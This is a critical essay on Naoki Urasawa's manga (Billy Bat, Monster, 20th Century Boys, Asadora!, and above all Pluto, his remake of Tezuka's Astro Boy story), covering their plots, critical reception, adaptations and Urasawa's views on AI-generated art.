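*Billy Bat* spreads a single puzzle over most of human history. In 1949 Kevin Yamagata, a Japanese-American artist, draws a popular comic about a detective bat. He learns that he may have unknowingly copied the bat from a picture he saw while serving in occupied Japan. He goes back to ask its creator for permission and gets caught up in a murder. The bat turns out to be ancient. Judas Iscariot sees Jesus draw it, sixteenth-century ninja kill for a scroll connected with it, and Neil Armstrong finds it on the Moon.

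Urasawa and Nagasaki spent four years on ideas for Billy Bat. Their ideas included the real, unsolved death in July 1949 of Sadanori Shimoyama, the first president of Japan's national railways, which may have been murder or suicide. Nagasaki also wanted the bat to be the first image of God that humans ever saw. Readers can't work out what the bat is from clues, so they keep reading to find out where it will turn up next and whether it means well. Even the characters who talk to it disagree about its intentions.

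Urasawa drew the serial's first two chapters as if they were Yamagata's own comic, in full colour, with the edges of the pages browned like old paper. Some readers complained online, and Nagasaki thought they had lost a good part of their audience because of it. Urasawa enjoys this sort of deception. Bleeding Cool reports that at Lucca he praised *Fargo* for opening with the words "This is a true story" when its directors were clearly lying, and said he would like to begin a manga the same way.

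The English edition has only just started. Publishers Weekly listed the first volume, translated by Kristi Iwashiro for the Kana imprint, among its top ten manga for spring 2026. That volume came out on 2 June, with an announced first printing of 85,000 copies. The second followed on 1 September, the third is due on 8 December, and Kana has scheduled two more for 2027. At one volume a quarter, English readers will get the twentieth and last in 2031, almost fifteen years after the series ended in Japan.

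### Sprawl and weak endings

The most common complaint about these serials is that they grow too large and end badly. Brienza's review, *Monster GN 17-18*, covers the volumes in which Tenma and two other characters separately reach a small German town for the finale. She felt that they never satisfactorily explained Johan's "supremely scrambled psyche", and thought people would enjoy the series as long as they didn't worry too much about whether it made sense. She had already objected to the time Urasawa spends on minor characters who are soon dead or forgotten. Kimlinger gave volumes 8 and 9 an A at Anime News Network but thought an occasional chapter felt like filler.

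Others were happy to follow wherever the story led. Collins (2010), in *Comics Time*, joked that the size of the cast already made *The Lord of the Rings* look like *No Exit*, a play with three main characters, and Urasawa was still adding people in volume 18. Yet Collins always felt that Urasawa was "totally in control", and trusted each new idea to connect with an earlier one. Smith (2009), in *Monster 18 by Naoki Urasawa*, gave the last volume an A. Kimlinger, writing about the very faithful animated version, argued that no climax could have lived up to the build-up.

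Kimlinger is probably right, but Urasawa chose the build-up. Brienza's point about Johan is harder to answer. Urasawa gave away the killer's name so early that the killer's nature became the main question, and a reader who finds the orphanage and the experiments inadequate as an explanation has waited 18 volumes for very little. Urasawa may have meant to leave Johan partly unexplained. He clearly didn't neglect the ending, since he told Osmond he had put his whole soul into the final chapter.

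*20th Century Boys* is harder to defend, because its mystery is who Friend is, and that needs a definite answer. In the original version, a classmate called Fukubei is Friend until an assassin shoots him, and then another classmate, Katsumata, takes over. Urasawa didn't name Katsumata until the last chapter of *21st Century Boys*, the 16-chapter sequel that began eight months after the main serial stopped. The Slings and Arrows review of *20th Century Boys: The Perfect Edition Volume 11* calls the end of the main serial "very strange" and says it needs an explanation that only the sequel provides. The review also notes how few of the leading characters have really died. Kenji and two of his friends return after readers had good reason to think they were dead, and readers who notice the pattern will worry less the next time a character seems to die.

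Urasawa changed the sequel's solution nine years after publishing it. Ressler (2016), in *Naoki Urasawa's 21st Century Boys Gets New Ending in Manga's 'Complete Edition'*, reported that a one-volume reissue that December would have a specially made ending. In this version Kenji realises that Fukubei died soon after leaving primary school and that Katsumata had been impersonating him ever since. The English Perfect Edition also has the new ending, according to Viz Media. Having one Friend is tidier than having two, but the mystery never depended much on its clues if Urasawa could replace the culprit so late.

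Many readers don't seem to mind. An Anime News Network reviewer of volume 16 wondered whether the latest arc was the real endgame and answered, "Who cares?" Mark Sammut of Comic Book Resources was more mixed about *Billy Bat*, finding its first half incredibly strong but the whole somewhat unfocused.

Urasawa usually ends a series at about twenty volumes, a habit he connects with the clear endings of Tezuka's stories. This limits how far his plots sprawl, but he still has to find an ending for whatever he has improvised by then. *20th Century Boys* ran to 22 volumes and needed two more to finish the story.

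### Asadora!

*Asadora!*, which Urasawa writes without Nagasaki, has a simpler plan. It follows one woman's life from 1959 to 2020, when a huge monster rampages through Tokyo. The title refers to NHK's morning television dramas, which often follow a heroine from childhood. Asa Asada is twelve when a typhoon strikes Nagoya. She is running to fetch a doctor for her mother, who is in labour, when a burglar kidnaps her by mistake. He was a wartime pilot, and the two end up in a stolen plane, dropping food to flood victims. From the air they see an enormous footprint.

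Urasawa worked backwards from a crisis he wanted Asa to face in an aeroplane at the 1964 Tokyo Olympics. She had to be seventeen by then, old enough for a pilot's licence. He later found out about the 1959 typhoon and realised she would have been twelve when it hit. The monster comes from his childhood, when as many as twenty typhoons a year hit Japan and families boarded up their windows. He told the press at Lucca that he used to think monsters caused the typhoons.

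Urasawa rarely shows the monster in Asadora!. The critic Reuben Baron found the first volume so convincing as historical fiction that he was almost surprised when the science fiction returned in its last two pages. Even Viz Media's blurb for the ninth English volume calls the monster only "that thing". Meanwhile, Asa runs an aircraft company, helps her friends out of trouble and secretly fights the monster for the government. Urasawa told Cirone that the hardest part was capturing the daily life of a normal woman and finding out how she got to where she is today. Readers already know that the monster will reach Tokyo, and they wonder what Asa will have become by then. This is a mystery in Urasawa's broad sense of the word, which doesn't require a culprit.

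*Asadora!* is still unfinished in late 2026. Pineda reports in *Naoki Urasawa's Asadora! Manga Resumes After 8-Month Hiatus* that it returned on 23 March after an eight-month break, on a fortnightly schedule. Shogakukan published the tenth volume on 30 September, 22 months after the ninth, which is set in 1968. If Urasawa stops near twenty volumes again, he has about ten left to cover the next half-century, and will probably have to jump forward in time as he did in *20th Century Boys*.

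## Pluto, a murder mystery made from an Astro Boy story

Urasawa began most of his suspense serials without knowing how they would end, but *Pluto* had an ending before he drew a page because it is a remake. It retells "The Greatest Robot on Earth", a 1964 story from *Astro Boy*, Osamu Tezuka's manga about a boy robot called Atom. Tezuka (1928–1989) was the most influential manga artist of the post-war decades and Atom is his most famous character, so Urasawa's Japanese readers already knew the character, and many knew the plot.

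### Tezuka's story

A deposed sultan wants to own the strongest robot in the world. A scientist, Abullah, builds him Pluto, a horned giant with a million horsepower, and the sultan orders Pluto to destroy the seven robots who might dispute the title. Pluto has no grudge against any of them. He fights them one after another, and some, including Gesicht, a robot detective from Germany, last only a few pages. Atom, the Japanese robot among the seven, has just 100,000 horsepower, so his creator, Professor Tenma, increases it to a million.

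By then Pluto has met Atom's little sister, Uran, and grown fond of her. He and Atom stop a volcanic eruption together, and afterward Pluto no longer wants to fight him. Then an even stronger robot called Bora appears, and Pluto dies fighting it. Atom is left hoping that robots will one day get along.

Urasawa was about four when he read the *Astro Boy* story. He told the *Daily Yomiuri* in 2009 that he felt he had been told a very deep story for adults, about the emptiness of war rather than a good robot beating bad ones. He also said it was never meant for children, which can't be literally true, since Tezuka drew *Astro Boy* for a boys' magazine.

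Ten years later he told Crunchyroll, in remarks that Popverse quotes, that people wrongly think of Tezuka as light-hearted because the animated versions made his work wholesome. Anyone who adapts him properly, Urasawa said, will "naturally end up with a very dark story". He has a point, since the reluctant killer in Tezuka's original destroys one likeable robot after another to satisfy a rich man's vanity. But *Pluto* is much darker than its source, because Urasawa added a war, a murdered child robot and a hero who has killed a man.

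### Permission from Tezuka's son

In Tezuka's manga, Atom's birthday is 7 April 2003. As the date approached, Urasawa planned to draw something short to celebrate. He then decided that such an important character deserved a long, serious version of "The Greatest Robot on Earth", his favourite *Astro Boy* story, but he wanted somebody else to draw it. Several people, including Nagasaki, told him to do it himself. He resisted until he and Nagasaki had talked the story through, and later said the result was "too good to let anybody else do".

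When Urasawa reread the original, some scenes he remembered were missing or different. He realised that he had been making up his own version in his head since childhood, long before anyone suggested a remake.

Urasawa, Nagasaki and a Shogakukan editor took the idea to Tezuka Productions, the company that manages Tezuka's work. Macoto Tezka, Tezuka's son, heard about it in the winter of 2002 and politely refused. A new *Astro Boy* television series and other events were already on the way, and he didn't want to look as if he were cashing in on the birthday. He thought other artists could have their turn later. Urasawa persisted, with rough sketches of the kind of story he had in mind.

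They met over dinner on 28 March 2003, ten days before the birthday, and Tezka gave his permission on the condition that Urasawa tell the story in his own style rather than imitate Tezuka. Tezka also asked him to rethink the character designs. He supervised the serial, which started in *Big Comic Original* on 5 September.

A shoulder injury interrupted *20th Century Boys* in 2003, and Urasawa even thought about giving up drawing manga. Because he didn't know whether his body could handle a second serial, *Pluto* ran only once a month, in every other issue of its magazine. He kept closely to this schedule, publishing 65 chapters in 68 months.

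### From a series of fights to an investigation

Urasawa and Nagasaki turned a story of fewer than 200 pages into eight volumes. Their biggest change was to make Gesicht, who barely appears in Tezuka's version, the main character. He is now a detective for Europol, the European police agency, with a human face, a wife called Helena and bad dreams. Atom doesn't appear until about the end of the first volume, when he looks like an ordinary small boy.

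The story starts with the deaths of Mont Blanc, a Swiss mountain guide and the first of the seven great robots to die, and a man who worked to protect the laws giving robots equal rights. In both cases the killer arranged objects around the victim's head to look like horns. The evidence suggests that the killer is a robot, but no robot has killed a human for eight years. Gesicht visits the last one to do so, Brau 1589, in the prison where it lies pinned by a spear, much as the FBI trainee in *The Silence of the Lambs* consults a captive murderer.

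Tezuka shows Pluto arriving and fighting, while Urasawa mostly shows what he leaves behind, or a tornado with something inside it. In Urasawa's version, the chapter named after Pluto is the 22nd, and "I Am Pluto" is the 44th. Tezuka used the victims mainly as opponents for Pluto, but Urasawa spends whole chapters on their home lives before anything happens to them. Brando, a Turkish wrestler, has a robot wife and five human children. Epsilon, an Australian robot who runs on light, looks after war orphans.

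The 39th Central Asian War connects the victims. The United States of Thracia accused Persia of hiding robots of mass destruction, inspectors went to look for them, and Thracia invaded although there were none. Most of the seven robots fought in the war, but Epsilon refused and Atom went as a peace ambassador. The human victims had belonged to the inspection team. The killings are revenge for the invasion, in which Abullah lost his family and most of his own body. He has a much better reason for them than the sultan in the original story, who wanted to own a champion.

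The model is obviously the Iraq War, as Jason Thompson pointed out. American and allied forces had invaded Iraq eight days before the dinner with Macoto Tezka, and over the next few years, while *Pluto* was running, inspectors failed to find the weapons that had justified the invasion. The parallel puts the emptiness of war, which Urasawa had felt in the story when he was four, at the centre of the plot. It also makes the politics rather blunt. Thracia's president takes advice from a sentient supercomputer that speaks through a teddy bear, and neither has much of the ambiguity Urasawa gives his murderers.

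Urasawa kept more of Tezuka's story than the new plot suggests. Uran still befriends Pluto before she knows who he is, Bora still arrives at the end, and there is still a volcano. Fusanosuke Natsume also found references to Tezuka's other work, including a police car shaped like a dog and a worn-out robot maid who may come from *Phoenix*. EBSCO's *Pluto* describes the drawing as more realistic than Tezuka's. SF Encyclopedia classes the serial as "Recursive SF", or science fiction made from earlier science fiction.

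### Hatred

Tezuka's Pluto kills because his owner tells him to. In Urasawa's remake, robots can hate, though most people in their world assume they can't. Much of the second half is about what hatred does to them.

Gesicht finds that someone has erased part of his memory. He and Helena had adopted a battered child robot that he bought from a scrap dealer, and a man who preyed on robot children destroyed the child. Gesicht eventually remembers that he cornered this man and shot him dead, which the law forbids and a robot's programming should prevent. His superiors covered up the killing by deleting his memory of it. But his hatred remained and came back as dreams, so for years he has hated someone he can't remember. He is then assigned to protect the dead man's brother, Adolf Haas, who belongs to an anti-robot group and knows what Gesicht did.

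Professor Tenma gave his perfect robot six billion personalities, one for everybody on Earth, and it never woke up because it had too many possible selves to sort through. He believed only an extreme emotion could upset the balance and force it to become someone. Abullah supplied his hatred as he was dying, and the robot woke up convinced it was Abullah. It then put the mind of Sahad into the fighting body called Pluto. Sahad was a gentle robot who wanted to make the desert bloom, and Abullah had treated him as a son.

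This is fanciful as a theory of machine minds but works better as a description of grief. A person with six billion equally good reasons to do anything might well do nothing, and hatred at least makes the choice simple. Urasawa and Nagasaki then test the idea on Atom, whom Pluto has left lifeless. Tenma revives him with the memories of Gesicht, who is also dead by then. Atom wakes up full of Gesicht's hatred and writes out the formula for a bomb that could destroy the planet. When he has Pluto at his mercy, he stops because he remembers what Gesicht concluded at the end of his life, that nothing comes of hatred. Atom and Pluto then save people from a volcano, as they did in the 1964 story.

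### A thriller with a known ending

Like *Monster* and *20th Century Boys*, *Pluto* follows an investigator who traces murders back to something that people in power have covered up, and the answer takes years to emerge. SF Encyclopedia traces this mixture of police story and conspiracy thriller to *Monster* and finds it in all of Urasawa's major work since. As in *Monster*, the culprit's name is no secret. It is printed on the cover of every volume, but readers have to wait to learn why Pluto kills and what kind of person he is.

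Tezuka's plot also let Urasawa build suspense in a way he couldn't elsewhere. Anyone who remembered the original knew that Pluto had killed Gesicht, so when the detective plans a holiday with his wife, they could suspect that he would never take it. Gesicht does die, with almost a third of the story left, though not in the same way as in Tezuka's version. The danger is more convincing than in *20th Century Boys* because Tezuka had already decided most of the deaths.

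Urasawa usually improvises his thrillers. Here he could still invent a war, a marriage and an erased memory, but he was always heading towards a fight between Atom and Pluto and the arrival of Bora. That probably helps explain why this serial is much shorter than his other thrillers, and why critics complained less about its ending. Carlo Santos of Anime News Network disliked the "pointless little flourishes" in the seventh volume, such as a creepy children's song and a symbolic crack in a wall, but thought the last volume worked on every level. The monthly schedule may also have helped by giving Urasawa and Nagasaki longer to think about each chapter.

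Other reviewers were more positive from the start. Deb Aoki of About.com gave the first volume five out of five for its storytelling and "uncommon emotional depth", and Joseph Luster of *Otaku USA* thought it should be required reading even for people who don't read comics. *Pluto* has sold more than 10 million copies.

In 2019, Cirone asked Urasawa what he would tell a young artist who wanted to remake one of Urasawa's stories. He laughed as he answered, "Don't do it!", but his reasons were serious. He had understood the gravity of adapting a master like Tezuka, the pressure and the struggle had been intense, and he thought such pressure could damage an artist's health. He likely meant the health warning literally, since he had considered retiring because of his shoulder just as *Pluto* was starting. He gave Crunchyroll the same advice that year and said he would never do another remake.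 Nagasaki had ruled out another for himself in 2009. Neither man seems to have objected to the result.

### On stage and on Netflix

Universal and the animation company Illumination bought the film rights to *Pluto* in 2010, but no film has followed. Sidi Larbi Cherkaoui directed a stage version in Tokyo in 2015, with projected images and the dancer and actor Mirai Moriyama as Atom, and revived it for a European tour in 2018. Michael Billington of *The Guardian* gave the London performance three stars. He found it visually spectacular but was not moved by it, and he felt it never explained how humans and robots could usefully live together.

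The animated series came out on Netflix on 26 October 2023 in eight episodes of about an hour each, one for each volume of the manga. Toshio Kawaguchi directed it for Studio M2, and Urasawa acted as an adviser. M2's founder, Masao Maruyama, began his career at Tezuka's animation studio and later co-founded Madhouse, which animated Urasawa's *Yawara!*, *Master Keaton* and *Monster*.

Maruyama was 82 when the series was finished. Cartoon Brew's *M2 Founder Masao Maruyama On His Studio’s ‘Pluto’ Adaptation* quotes him as saying that he had expected to die before it was complete, and that perhaps he couldn't "kick the bucket" until he had made it. Urasawa joked that Maruyama had used his mortality as leverage to get the project started.

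Netflix's first announcement described a world where humans and robots live "in complete harmony". Its later *Emotionally Charged Trailer Offers a Thrilling Glimpse into the ‘PLUTO’ Anime Adaptation* called this "a fragile harmony", which is much closer to the story. In the trailer, Mont Blanc stands on a battlefield and wonders what he is doing there. Dexerto's *Pluto creator opens up on “monumental” Astro Boy reboot* noted that the series had a score of 100% on Rotten Tomatoes, meaning that every review the site had counted was favourable.

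### Urasawa on AI

The characters in *Pluto* say a lot about artificial minds, but their opinions aren't necessarily Urasawa's. In first-volume chapters from the winter of 2003–2004, for example, a blind composer named Paul Duncan forbids his robot butler, North No. 2, to touch the piano because he thinks a machine can't make real music. North No. 2, who fought in the war and never wants to fight again, keeps trying to learn. He works out a childhood melody that Duncan has been humming in his sleep, and Duncan relents and starts to teach him. The reader is meant to sympathize with the robot.

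Urasawa's own remarks came about twenty years later, after AI image generators had become common, and they are about drawing rather than robots. In an interview in October 2023, the month the series came out, he described looking at an AI-generated picture, admiring one of its lines and being horrified that he had.

He made a different argument in a television interview, saying that people had wanted to do the tasks AI now does for them and that by giving those tasks away "we're letting them have all the fun". He enjoys every stage, from the sketch to the shading, and expects he would have no fun if he handed it all over. Popverse's *Naoki Urasawa’s new manga asks what creativity means* quotes the interview without giving the programme or date, so he may have said this before or after his remark about the line.

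This argument is about the artist's pleasure, and it would hold even if the machine drew better than he does. It is less useful to an artist who finds shading a chore, or to a publisher who only wants the pages. Urasawa shares the drawing with two assistants, so he must be willing to share some of the fun. It also isn't a reason to object to North No. 2, who plays the piano because he longs to and doesn't replace anyone by doing so.

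Popverse connects Urasawa's views on AI with his attachment to physical media. He kept his manga out of digital editions until 2021. Popverse also describes his new serial, *The Final Manga Classroom*, as criticising the rise of AI in comics, which goes further than the publicity does. The July 2026 issue of *Big Comic Original Zōkan*, a special edition of the magazine that ran *Pluto*, announced the serial for 12 August and asked what challenge Urasawa could be taking on in an age when AI does everything. In Loo's translation, the magazine added that even inconvenient times had something that "sparkled because it took time to hone with two hands", and that people should return to the past now and then.

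The slogans come from the magazine, though they sound like things Urasawa might say. Srivastava (2026), in *Legendary Creator Returns With a New Look At The Manga Perfect Story*, took them to mean that the plot is set in a world run by AI, and predicted another psychological thriller. They could just as easily describe the present day, and the serial's title would suit a story about teaching people to draw. Srivastava's article appeared the day after the planned launch but treats the serial as forthcoming and describes nothing from the first chapter.

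According to Popverse, the *Zōkan* comes out on the 12th of every even-numbered month, so only two chapters, in August and October, can appear before the issue due on 12 December 2026. Srivastava expected a chapter every month. Urasawa planned to draw the manga alongside his work on *Asadora!* and a weekly radio programme with the comedian Junji Takada.
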